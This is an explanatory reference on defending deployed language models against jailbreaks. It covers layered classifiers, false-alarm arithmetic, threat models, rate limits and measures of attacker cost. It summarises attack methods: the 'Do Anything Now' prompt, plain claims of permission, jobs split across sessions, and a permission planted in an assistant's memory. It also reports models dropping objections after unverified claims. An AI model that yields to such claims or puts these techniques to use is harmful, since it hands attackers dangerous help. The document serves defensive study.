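# Defending Deployed Language Models Against Jailbreaks That Change Over Time: Threat Models, Rate Limits and Monitoring

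## What jailbreaks are and why defences against them are built to buy time

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. The companies that run the most capable models, such as OpenAI (GPT) and Anthropic (Claude), train them to decline some requests, chiefly for help with making weapons or breaking into computers. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it gives such help anyway. Jailbreaks have existed since the first public chatbots. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes "Do Anything Now", a block of text that users of the first ChatGPT could add to almost any forbidden question to get an answer.

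The best-defended models now resist tricks of that kind, but new jailbreaks keep appearing, and developers have settled for a more modest goal than stopping them all. Anthropic's launch announcement for two of its models, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes the goal as making any remaining jailbreaks so slow and costly that the company can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale.

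### The layers around a model

Refusal training acts on the model itself. The developer trains it on examples of requests it should decline, and rewards it for declining them.

The developer places classifiers around the model. These are separate, usually smaller models that check what the user sends and what the main model writes, and block or flag whatever looks harmful. An output classifier can check an answer as it is being written and cut it off partway. Some newer classifiers check the answer together with the question, because a harmful answer can look innocent on its own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this change in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and found that it roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, from about 19 per million queries to about 9, though the second figure is based on only two weaknesses.

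Account controls determine who may use the model and how freely. A developer can verify identities, reserve some abilities for vetted users and ban accounts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards for its model GPT-6 Astra, which include a stricter refusal boundary for accounts that the company rates as higher risk. Finally, staff and automated tools review stored conversations for misuse that went undetected at the time. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days for this purpose, and this policy has hurt it somewhat with customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, explains that developers stack these measures because each has known limits.

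A harmless example shows how the layers work together. A publisher runs a model that chats with readers about its detective novels, and wants it never to name the murderer. A reader who asks outright gets a polite refusal, then rewords the question until one version gets past the refusal training. The input classifier may still recognise the request. If it doesn't, the output classifier may stop the reply before the name appears. If both miss, the reader has a working jailbreak. But the account now has forty refused attempts on it, perhaps enough for a suspension, and the publisher's staff can find the successful wording in the logs and train the classifiers on it. So a jailbreak has to get past the refusal training and both classifiers within a single exchange. Account controls and log review can still act afterwards, but too late to keep the murderer's name from this reader.

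### What the rates measure

The attack success rate measures the whole system: it is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful help sought. A detector such as a classifier has a false negative rate, the share of attacks it misses, and a false positive rate, the share of harmless requests it flags. An attack that the detector misses can still fail, because the model may refuse it. If a classifier misses 10 attacks in 100 and the model refuses 6 of those 10, the false negative rate is 10% and the attack success rate is 4%. In OpenAI's own tests with cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The 8.5% that Astra did not refuse would still have had to get past the other layers.

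A low average success rate can be misleading because an attacker may be able to reuse a single success. If one attempt in ten thousand works, the rate is only 0.01%, but the danger depends on whether that jailbreak is narrow or universal. In the publisher's case, wording that reveals the ending of one novel is narrow, and wording that works for most of the catalogue is universal. Cunningham and colleagues call a strategy universal if it consistently gets past the safeguards on a majority of the test questions in one domain, such as chemical weapons. CNAS uses the term more broadly to include jailbreaks that work across unrelated domains. Under either definition, an attacker with a universal jailbreak doesn't have to find a new one for every question, which matters because an attack with serious consequences usually involves many questions.

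### Why a 1% error rate is heavy

Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, of which 100 are attacks. Its classifier catches 95 attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations, or 9,999. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 10,100 flagged conversations are attacks. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each would need about 336 hours to review one day's flags. If the classifier blocks conversations instead of flagging them, it wrongly denies answers to nearly ten thousand people a day. The table repeats the calculation with lower false positive rates, assuming the classifier still catches 95 attacks.

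| False positive rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Attacks flagged | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.38% | 3,800 | 95 | 2.4% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 95 | 16% |

The two lower rates come from working systems. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's first paper on the method, reported that its classifiers caused about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the share of real traffic flagged to 0.05%. Both figures include any real attacks in the traffic, but there are too few to matter much. Part of the improvement came from using two stages. A classifier that needs little compute reads everything and passes whatever looks suspicious, about a tenth of traffic in one version, to a more accurate classifier that needs more. A false alarm at the first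 stage therefore uses some extra compute but doesn't cause a refusal.

This arithmetic also applies outside language models. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate, more than the detection rate, limits what a detector of network break-ins can do. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured the effect on a related problem, detecting AI agents that an outsider has taken over. One detector ranked an attacked run above an unattacked one about 88% of the time, a respectable score. It still raised 12 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of runs and the threshold was set to catch four in five attacks. If attacks had made up 0.1% of runs, only 0.4% of its alerts would have been real.

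False positives also disproportionately affect people whose harmless questions resemble harmful ones. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) gives the examples of someone asking about Harry Potter's criminal history and a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to look out for. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) points out that because harmless prompts far outnumber attacks, even small cuts in the false positive rate save a provider a lot of labour.

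A developer can always miss fewer attacks by accepting more false alarms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this extra caution a "safety margin". The company sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe pass. Some jailbreaks get through only requests in this margin and unlock nothing dangerous, and Anthropic classes these jailbreaks as minor. The company made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and at release the classifiers triggered in just under 5% of sessions. Anthropic sent flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them, which made false alarms less disruptive.

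### Why nobody promises a model that cannot be jailbroken

Refusal training and classifiers both separate harmful requests from harmless ones using a boundary learned from examples. CNAS argues that more and better examples make this boundary more accurate but never exact, so some harmful requests will always fall on the wrong side of it, and a patient attacker can look for them. Better learning also would not change the fact that much of the knowledge at issue serves both attack and defence. In cybersecurity, as Anthropic noted when it detailed Fable 5's safeguards, a legitimate security test differs from a crime in who is doing the work and with whose permission. The text of a request often does not show this.

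Published evidence supports this argument. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025 that its testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had examined. Cunningham and colleagues' paid bounty programme found no fully universal jailbreak against their two-stage system, but they add in a footnote that experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic says that full robustness is probably impossible.

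The same evidence shows that jailbreaking can become much harder. The UK institute compared the biological misuse safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert got through one system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, but needed over 7 hours and a new jailbreak for the other. The institute found almost no correlation between capability and robustness, and attributed differences in robustness to how much effort developers had put into defence.

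### Hosted and downloadable models

All of this assumes a hosted model, which runs on the developer's or a partner's computers and is reached over the internet. The developer can retrain a classifier, tighten a threshold or withdraw the model at any time after release, and the change applies to every user's next request. Repairs can also accumulate. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes rerunning jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing against Astra to make sure that they were still blocked.

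An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download. Its developer has none of these powers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such releases irreversible because nobody can recall the weights. A user can switch off any accompanying classifier and cheaply train away the refusals, and the developer has no account to ban and no logs to read. A jailbreak that works on a given copy keeps working. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the UK institute, estimated that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

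Any remaining protection for a downloadable model has to be in the weights before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) identifies careful filtering of the training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove afterwards. However, the Frontier Model Forum notes that a user can restore the missing knowledge through further training or by including it in the prompt. The time it takes to close a jailbreak in a downloadable model is therefore effectively infinite, and the methods in the rest of this reference apply to hosted models.

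### Protection, detection and reaction

Network security faced the same problem of walls that nobody could guarantee. The security writer Winn Schwartau proposed measuring defence in time instead of strength. Slides from a later talk by Schwartau date the model to 1994; the full statement came from Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, an article in the journal *Computers & Security*, and a book, *Time Based Security* (1999), followed. The idea comes from safes and vaults, which people rate by how long they hold out against a given tool. Let P be the time for which the protection holds, D the time the defender takes to detect the attack and R the time the defender takes to react. The system is secure if

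P > D + R.

In a shorter account of the method, Schwartau argues that nobody knows P for computer networks, so a cautious defender should set it to zero. The exposure time is then the detection time plus the reaction time, E = D + R. For example, if a jeweller's window breaks instantly, the alarm trips within a second and the police take two minutes to arrive, the thieves have 121 seconds, and the owner needs to work out how much they can take in that time. In an article for Times Higher Education, Schwartau concludes that defenders should rely less on protection and more on speeding up detection and reaction, because only those two can be measured.

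Limited data suggest that real networks have fallen well short of the inequality. In *When to Invest in Security?*, Farhang and Grossklags (2017) examined 1,795 publicly disclosed hacking and malware incidents. Only 150 had an exact recorded discovery time, which averaged 198 days. Only five had an exact record of how long the intruders took to get data out, and in the four of those with a comparable discovery time, the data had left before anyone noticed.

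For jailbreaks the three quantities become the time to find one, the time to notice it and the time to close it. Start the clock when an attacker begins to search. The attacker finds a working jailbreak, and first uses it, at time F. The defender notices at time N, counted from the same start, and then needs a further time C to close it. The exposure window is the time from the first successful use of the jailbreak until it no longer works:

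exposure window = N + C − F, or zero if that is negative.

The window is zero when F > N + C, which is Schwartau's rule. Suppose the search takes 7 hours. A defender who notices the failed attempts after 2 hours and suspends the account an hour later stops the search before it finds a jailbreak. Now suppose the defender can see only successes, notices two days after the first one, and needs five more days to retrain a classifier. The window is seven days, whether the search took 7 hours or 700. A longer search shrinks the window only if the defender can see the search, which is a strong reason to watch failed attempts as closely as successful ones.

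Every burglar has to cut through a vault's steel afresh, but once one person finds a jailbreak, a thousand others can copy it. For the copiers, F is close to zero, as it is for the thieves at the jeweller's window. Banning the finder's account therefore stops only one user from using the jailbreak. To stop everyone, the developer has to change the model or its classifiers.

### What the time is good for

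While an attacker is still searching for a jailbreak, the developer can spot the attempts and cut off the account. Once a jailbreak is in use, a short exposure window limits how many people copy it and how much they get out of the model. This helps most when the attacker needs the model over many sessions, as in a long intrusion into a computer network, and least when a single answer is enough. Over a longer period, strong safeguards on the most capable models also delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. The UK AI Security Institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". In the meantime, governments can pass rules and defenders can use the same ability, for instance to repair software before criminals can attack it.

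Defences that buy time cannot take back an answer an attacker already has, or protect anyone from a different model with weaker safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that the cost of jailbreaking four leading models differed more than a hundredfold, and an attacker can choose the cheapest. The UK institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones as of late 2025, so a hosted model's safeguards can hold back a given ability for only about that long before anyone can download a comparable model.

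## Writing a threat model and keeping it current

A threat model is a written account of who may attack a system, why, how and with what resources. Developers need one before they choose safeguards, because a safeguard that stops one attacker can barely slow another. An identity check may deter a teenager with a free account, but a state agency can supply false papers. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide from the US standards agency, recommends writing threat models before training begins, based on the abilities the developer expects the model to have.

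### From a harm to a list of safeguards

The writer starts with the harm and works backwards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) suggests looking first for the most severe outcomes, by studying past disasters and asking specialists. The harm has to be specific enough to suggest what the attacker would have to do, such as "someone who cannot program knocks a hospital's website offline for a day" rather than "cyberattacks".

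The writer next describes the actor, with separate entries for skill, money and patience because they matter at different points. An unskilled actor needs help with more steps, a rich one can buy more accounts, and a patient one will sit through more refusals. NIST also asks how many such people there are and how motivated they are. One ability may need several profiles, since a criminal gang and a government would use an automatic search for software flaws differently. The writer then records what access the actor has, such as a free chat window or a paid account with an assistant that can run commands.

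The route to harm is the series of steps from intention to damage. For each step, the writer asks how much the model adds to what the actor could already get elsewhere. NIST calls this addition the marginal risk. The Frontier Model Forum advises looking for bottlenecks, the steps that stop most would-be attackers today, and concentrating safeguards there. The model may have no part in some steps, such as obtaining a controlled material, and existing controls on those steps may matter more than anything the developer does.

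Finally, the writer matches each step with a safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes three kinds: system safeguards, which stop people with access from getting harmful help; access safeguards, which keep such people out; and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other two effective over time. The institute also asks developers to state what the safeguards must achieve, against whom and under what assumptions.

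A threat model for a hosted coding assistant might consider a low-skilled actor who wants to sell attacks that flood websites with traffic until the sites stop responding. The actor has an ordinary paid account, a small budget and a month of free evenings.

| Step | What the assistant could add | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Open an account | Nothing | Payment and identity checks |
| Get the software written | Nearly everything, as the actor cannot program | Refusal training and classifiers |
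| Gain control of many machines | Some help | Refusal training, classifiers and review of the whole conversation |
| Fix faults and keep the software running | Nearly everything, over many sessions | Account monitoring and suspension |
| Find customers | Very little | None by the developer; police and payment companies |

The bottlenecks are writing and fixing the software. Someone who cannot program has to keep coming back to the model for repairs, which gives the developer many chances to notice. The requirement might read, "A person without programming skill, using one ordinary account, must not obtain working attack software within a month." A developer can test that by giving a tester an ordinary account and a month. The threat model should also state the requirement's assumptions, such as that the actor doesn't already have a ready-made tool and won't switch to a model without safeguards.

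### Signals that force a revision

Each of those assumptions can fail after release. The Frontier Model Forum says that threat intelligence, capability tests, security research and incident reports should all lead to updates. A dynamic threat model names the signals in advance. Each signal also needs an owner and a deadline, or everyone may assume that somebody else is dealing with it. A company might assign them like this:

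| Signal | Question to reopen | Owner | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model capability | Which steps can the model now help with? | Head of capability testing | Before release |
| New product feature, such as tools or long memory | Does it open a route that the safeguards cannot see? | Manager of that product | Before launch |
| Jailbreak traded or published | Does it work, and who can now use it? | Threat-intelligence lead | Test in one day, revise in a week |
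| Rival model already gives the same help | Is this step still a bottleneck? | Head of risk assessment | One month |
| Sharp change in flagged traffic | Did the attacks change, or the customers? | Monitoring lead | Two days |
| No signal for a year | Does the whole document still hold? | Head of safeguards | Twelve months |

The yearly review has a precedent in the EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. According to *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, companies that sign the code must repeat their risk assessment at least every 12 months, and sooner if they doubt that their framework is adequate. *Overview of the Code of Practice*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that signatories must clearly assign oversight and ownership.

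A developer controls when it releases a model or a feature, so it can finish those revisions first. OpenAI did something similar in June 2025, setting out stronger safeguards, wider testing and extra security controls as its models approached the company's "high" threshold for biological capability. It said in August 2026 that it was applying the same principle to cyber capabilities. Features need the same preparation. For example, an assistant that remembers earlier conversations lets an attacker store a false claim for later use, and a safeguard that checks one conversation at a time may not detect where the claim came from. For Astra, OpenAI improved how its safeguards handle context across conversations.

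Outside events give the owner less time to respond. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026), a note from a security company, describes a post on a criminal forum one day after the public release of Fable 5. The poster claimed to have extracted and bypassed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. The owner's first job is to test this claim, because it is the kind a seller would make. Even if true, it would not show that anyone had got dangerous help past the classifiers. The UK institute also lists new agent frameworks, software that lets a model carry out long tasks, among the developments that may call for fresh testing.

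A rival model can also be a reason to lower the threat model's estimate of harm, since a jailbreak is less serious when the same help is freely available elsewhere. Changes in flagged traffic are harder to interpret. An increase may come from a new attack or from new legitimate users, such as a chemistry class, while a decrease may mean that attackers have given up or that they have found wording the classifier misses. Someone has to read a sample of the conversations to find out.

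### D-SEC: putting security and usability in one formula

A table of steps and safeguards doesn't tell a developer how strict to be. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, proposed a formal threat model that does, called D-SEC (Dynamic Security Utility Threat Model). It treats attackers and legitimate users as separate populations. Each person has a session of one or more messages and can use every reply to improve the next message. An attacker fails if the defence stops every attempt in the session. A legitimate user succeeds if the defence blocks nothing. The developer chooses the defence D that gives the highest value of

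V(D) = (1 − λ) Q(D) + λ R(D).

Q is security, which the researchers measure as the share of attacker sessions that fail. R is usability, the share of legitimate sessions that finish without being blocked. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, represents how much the developer cares about usability. At λ = 0 the best defence blocks everything, and at λ = 1 it blocks nothing.

A defense can look much less secure when measured by session instead of by single message. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others, a test of single messages would measure security at 99%. But an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, so security over such sessions is only 37%. Real attackers also learn from each refusal, which can make their later attempts more likely to work.

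To measure Q, the researchers used Gandalf, a public game in which a model guards a password and players try to talk it into revealing the password. Entering the right password proves that the attack worked, so nobody has to judge the model's answers. In October and November 2024 they ran a randomised version and collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players over 36,286 sessions. Each player got one of three OpenAI models in one of three roles: an open-ended chatbot, a summariser or a chatbot limited to one topic. The first level had no defence, and the second had a short instruction to keep the secret. Three stronger defences followed in random order: a filter for certain words, a separate model call that checked the exchange, and a long, detailed instruction. The last level combined them.

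Narrower roles were harder to attack. With GPT-4, players solved an average of 1.73 levels against the open-ended chatbot, 1.37 against the single-topic one and 1.28 against the summariser. Combining defences also helped. Everyone who reached the last level had already beaten each of the three stronger defences separately, but only 2.9% to 6.4% of them, depending on the role, beat the combination. When the researchers replayed attacks against each defence, only 14.5% of the attacks failed against all three, so the defences mostly blocked different attacks.

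The formula shows how much this protection reduces usability. Blocking a message when any of the three defences flagged it gave a security score of 0.87 and a usability score of 0.62. Blocking only when all three flagged it gave 0.15 for security and 0.99 for usability. The researchers then searched every possible rule for combining the three results.

| Weight on usability (λ) | V if any objection blocks | V if all three must object | V under the best rule |
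|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The usability scores come from 60 harmless prompts that the researchers wrote to be difficult, such as questions about ciphers and password safety. With GPT-4, the combined defence wrongly blocked 26.3% of these prompts but only 1.9% of a sample of ordinary ones. Defences can also reduce usability without blocking prompts. Under the long instruction, GPT-4's typical answer was about 15% shorter than with no defence.

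Pfister and colleagues also tested a rule that ends a session after three blocked messages. They applied it retrospectively to successful sessions in which none of the defences had caught the winning prompt. With the combined defence, the rule would have stopped 75% of these attacks, because the defence flagged the players' earlier attempts. The rule wrongly ends far more legitimate sessions when the false positive rate is high. If flags fall independently, a legitimate ten-message session has about a 51% chance of reaching three false alarms at the 26.3% rate, and less than a 0.1% chance at 1.9%.

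These results come from one narrow task and from models that are now old. Players could also quit at any time. On the undefended level, where the model had no instruction to keep the password secret, 10% to 17% of sessions still ended without the player getting it. Most of those players had presumably lost interest or misunderstood the game, but the formula counts them as defeated attackers. Someone with money at stake would be more patient, so the game probably overstates security against such an attacker. The formula also weights every success equally, although the researchers suggest weighting attacks by severity in practice.

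### What attackers' own logs show

Gandalf's players knew they were playing against a defence, whereas criminals mostly want to get work done. *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), by Cisco's threat-research group Talos, shows how they do this. Talos analysed prompt logs and other files that AI coding tools had left on attackers' machines. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers had exposed this material online by accident.

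Talos found that attackers usually claimed to have permission and the model complied, with no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks. They often claimed to own the target. Others described the work as a security contest or a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, or spread a risky job over several sessions. Larsen, in *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, cites independent evidence from Google's threat-intelligence group, which saw attackers pose as students in a security contest.

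One case resembles the worked example above. An actor with little understanding of programming said they were testing their home network's protection against floods of traffic. The model asked some questions and then wrote the basic software. It began to object only later, when the conversation turned to a large number of connected televisions, of which the actor seemed to control nearly 2,000, and it kept objecting after that. In terms of the table, the safeguard on writing the software failed, and the safeguard on repairs worked only in part, by making the actor argue for each one. A developer who read this log would want the model to check the actor's claim before writing anything, and would want its later objections to reach someone who can suspend the account.

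In another case, a bulk mailer wanted to send account notices to people who appeared never to have had an account. The model called the plan "phishing-adjacent", then dropped its objection when the mailer claimed, without evidence, that the recipients were former users. A fraudster went further and wrote a general permission into the assistant's long-term memory, which then applied to every later session. A review of the memory feature ought to look for this kind of attack before launch.

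Some refusals held. Models asked for a link to a bounty programme or a written scope of work, and one refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation. But one actor, after being refused, switched to an uncensored model, which completed the task.

Talos gives neither the total number of attackers nor a refusal rate, so we cannot convert its "most of the time" into an attack success rate. The sample is also skewed towards people careless enough to expose their own files. Talos could not always tell attackers from security professionals. One workspace listed the permitted targets and payments of a real bounty programme, and seemed to belong to a legitimate researcher whom the model was right to help.

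### Preparing for the wrong attacks

A defender who had prepared only for exotic attacks, such as encoded text or machine-generated strings, would have missed nearly everything Talos describes. Honest administrators write "this is my own server" every day, so a classifier would learn little from seeing the sentence in more jailbreaks. The developer has to check the claim, for example by asking for proof that the user controls the site, or by reserving the riskiest help for verified customers. To catch jobs split across sessions, the developer needs a record of what each account has already asked for. Refusing everyone who claims permission would also stop the attackers, but D-SEC's R would fall sharply for security professionals.

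Preparing only for what Talos saw would be just as wrong. Attackers made plain claims because those worked against the safeguards they met, which is little evidence of what they would try if the claims stopped working. Gandalf's players put in more effort as the defences improved. Against the open-ended GPT-4 chatbot, successful players needed 1.4 messages on average with no defence and 86.6 against the combination of defences. The game also showed the weakness of a defence built from known examples. The model call that checked each exchange had a list of familiar tricks in its instructions. It did well when an attack closely matched one of them, but worse than the researchers had expected on unfamiliar attacks.

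The most dangerous attackers may be missing from the record because skilled groups are less likely to leave their logs exposed. The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies' frameworks generally set no thresholds for these groups, although they may be capable of the greatest harm. Developers have to look for these attacks themselves. OpenAI uses intensive automated testing to find universal jailbreaks, and NIST recommends giving human testers extra access or an easier task when they have less time and expertise than the attackers they simulate.

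The threat model for a low-skilled actor should still begin with the plain claim, because the attacker can write it in one sentence and the developer can test it with almost no effort. If it works, that actor has no reason to try anything harder.

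## Measuring what it costs an attacker to get through

A threat model records how much money, skill and patience an attacker has. To judge whether a safeguard will stop that attacker, a developer also needs to know how much of each a jailbreak takes. The attack success rate, the figure testers publish most often, does not measure this. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models asked for a defamatory article. One complies at once, and the other complies only on the tenth attempt. A test that allows ten attempts gives both models an attack success rate of 100%, although the second took ten times the effort.

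Older branches of computer security measure a system by its work factor, the effort needed to break it. Jailbreak testers have tried measuring this effort in four units.

| Unit | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Setting rate limits and ban thresholds | One attempt may take a second to write or a week |
| Expert hours | Estimating the skilled labour an attack needs | Experts differ, and their tools improve |
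| Computation | Comparing automated attacks on one scale | Leaves out labour and the risk of a ban |
| Dollars | Comparing an attack with an attacker's budget | Depends on which costs the tester includes |

### Attempts

The simplest correction is to measure success on a single attempt. The security company Gray Swan publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a record of its tests on AI models, which gives the chance that one attempt obtains help with chemical or biological weapons. Gray Swan has run both the chemical and biological tests on 54 models. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% on the chemical test and 2.9% on the biological one, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% and 6.2%.

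Real attempts do not all have the same independent chance of success. If they did, an attacker on the chemical test would need about 50 attempts for an even chance of one success against Astra, and about 12 against Neon. Suppose instead that 14 in every 1,000 pairings of an attack with a request always work and the rest never do. Astra's score would still be 1.4%, but repeating a failed attempt would not help, and an attacker who already had one of the 14 would need only one try. Readers also cannot tell from the score whether any of the 14 uses a universal attack.

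Success rates vary between attackers as well as between attacks. Gray Swan collects attacks through public competitions in which people try to break anonymized models. Across 26 models, participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. But only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants ever succeeded, averaging about 133 successes each. The overall rate is therefore far higher than most participants' own rates, and probably lower than those of the best.

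### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute reports how long its own specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. It recorded 10 minutes for one system and 7 hours for another, both for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended domains. Davies, whose team did the testing, said that one model took about 5 hours to break for biological requests but about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. Among the latest models from different companies, times ranged from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. The institute explains that some classifiers cover only one category of request, and that a category with few legitimate uses is easier to block without turning away honest customers.

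*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that the team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, the institute's most recent published time. This may mean that strong protection has spread beyond biology, but we can't read it as a small decline from seven hours, because both the domain and the attackers are different. Davies says the team builds more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress, so a constant time could mean that defences and attacks improved together. As of late October 2026, UK AISI had listed no newer like-for-like comparison on its blog.

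Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", and one reason is luck. If a team finds a jailbreak every seven hours on average, and finds come at random, it has a 13% chance of succeeding within the first hour and a 14% chance of still searching after 14 hours. From one timed search, the team therefore can't tell a system that takes seven hours on average from one that takes four, although it can tell seven hours from ten minutes. The time also depends on skill, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer than its specialists.

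Hours also become harder to interpret as attackers automate, because an hour of automated prompting is not comparable with an hour of typing. The Star describes the team using its own algorithm to send thousands of prompts to another system, which eventually gave instructions for making a lethal mixture.

### Computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues count arithmetic operations so that they can compare handwritten and machine-generated attacks. A model with N parameters uses about 2NL operations to process L tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. An 8-billion-parameter model that writes 250 tokens therefore uses about 4 trillion operations. The researchers add up the operations of the target model, any second model that helps write the attack, and the model that grades the answers. They then plot the share of harmful requests that have succeeded against the average number of operations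 spent per request. Their main summary figure is the number of operations at which this share reaches 50%.

They ran three kinds of attack for up to ten steps each on ten small open models. A template attack uses a fixed list of known tricks. In a rewriting attack, a second model revises the prompt after each refusal. A gradient attack works out its text from a model's internal numbers and needs far more computation. The table gives the results for three sizes of Qwen2.5 on 200 harmful requests.

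| Parameters | Gradient attack: success in ten steps | Gradient attack: trillions of operations to reach 50% | Template attack: success in ten steps | Template attack: trillions of operations to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 99% | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 |
| 3 billion | 81% | 173.7 | 98% | 13.4 |
| 7 billion | 73% | 399.7 | 94% | 22.8 |

On the largest model, the gradient and template attacks have fairly similar success rates, but the gradient attack costs about 18 times as much. Going from the smallest model to the largest made the gradient attack 20 times as expensive and the template attack less than three times as expensive. Since an attacker can choose the cheaper template attack, the largest model is in practice only about three times as hard to break as the smallest.

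Safety training had similarly uneven effects. The researchers compared a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, with a version that had extra safety training. The extra training raised the computation needed for the template attack by 16% and for the rewriting attack by 43%. But it made the model more vulnerable to the gradient attack, which reached 50% success against the safety-trained version at 189 trillion operations and never reached it against the ordinary version. The researchers attribute this to the developers having trained the model on attacks in ordinary language, which gradient attacks don't resemble. In the safety-trained version, the computation needed also varied about fivefold between types of harm, with harassment requiring the most and cybercrime the least.

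An attacker who can't see a hosted model's weights can prepare a gradient attack on an open model and then try it on the hosted one. In a simulation of this with two open models, attacks prepared on the smallest Qwen2.5 model worked on 15% of requests to an 8-billion-parameter model, and extra computation soon stopped helping.

These results come from models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the researchers tried no attacks tailored to a particular defence. "Never reached 50%" means only that the attack did not reach 50% within ten steps, and by then the ordinary Qwen3-4B had already complied with 36% of requests. Even the more computationally demanding attack took only 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for a full run on 200 requests. Most importantly, counting operations does not capture the effect of banning accounts. If a ban after every fifth refusal forced the attacker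 to keep opening new accounts, the attack would become much harder, but the number of operations would stay the same.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, gives the cost in dollars of jailbreaking four leading hosted models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They assembled 67 techniques, most of them from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. They tested 1,500 of the more than 100 million valid combinations. The software picked 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced jailbreaker put together the other 500.

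The testers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber). Half are technical questions that would be dangerous to answer whatever the asker's stated purpose, and half are openly malicious. A combination counts as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 54 of a domain's 72 requests (75%). Testing every combination on every request was impractical, so the testers first tried each one on eight requests per domain and dropped it for that domain if fewer than four worked. The remaining combinations had to work on half of another 24 requests before the full test. An answer counted as a success only if all three automated graders agreed.

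Of the 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Dividing the money spent on each model by the number found gives about $58 and $278 per jailbreak. These figures apply to an attacker who chooses combinations at random. The expert did far better, with 385 successes out of 500 against Grok and 231 against Gemini. Grok also answered 15 of the 180 technical questions without a jailbreak when the testers asked up to ten times.

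Neither the random nor the expert combinations produced a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models seem to have different defences. When the testers sent the requests without a jailbreak, Anthropic's system blocked every one before Fable 5 began to answer. OpenAI's system blocked at least 80% of the biological and cyber requests at that stage, but less than 3% of the chemical ones. Sol presumably relied much more on its own refusals in chemistry.

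The $58 is an average over 63 jailbreaks, but an attacker needs only one and has to make sure that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost to someone who takes combinations in random order, screens each on eight requests, tests the promising ones on about a hundred, and stops at the first universal jailbreak:

cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination.

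The estimate is higher when the working combinations are close copies of each other, because a random search is less likely to find one of ten versions of the same trick than one of ten different tricks.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
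| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

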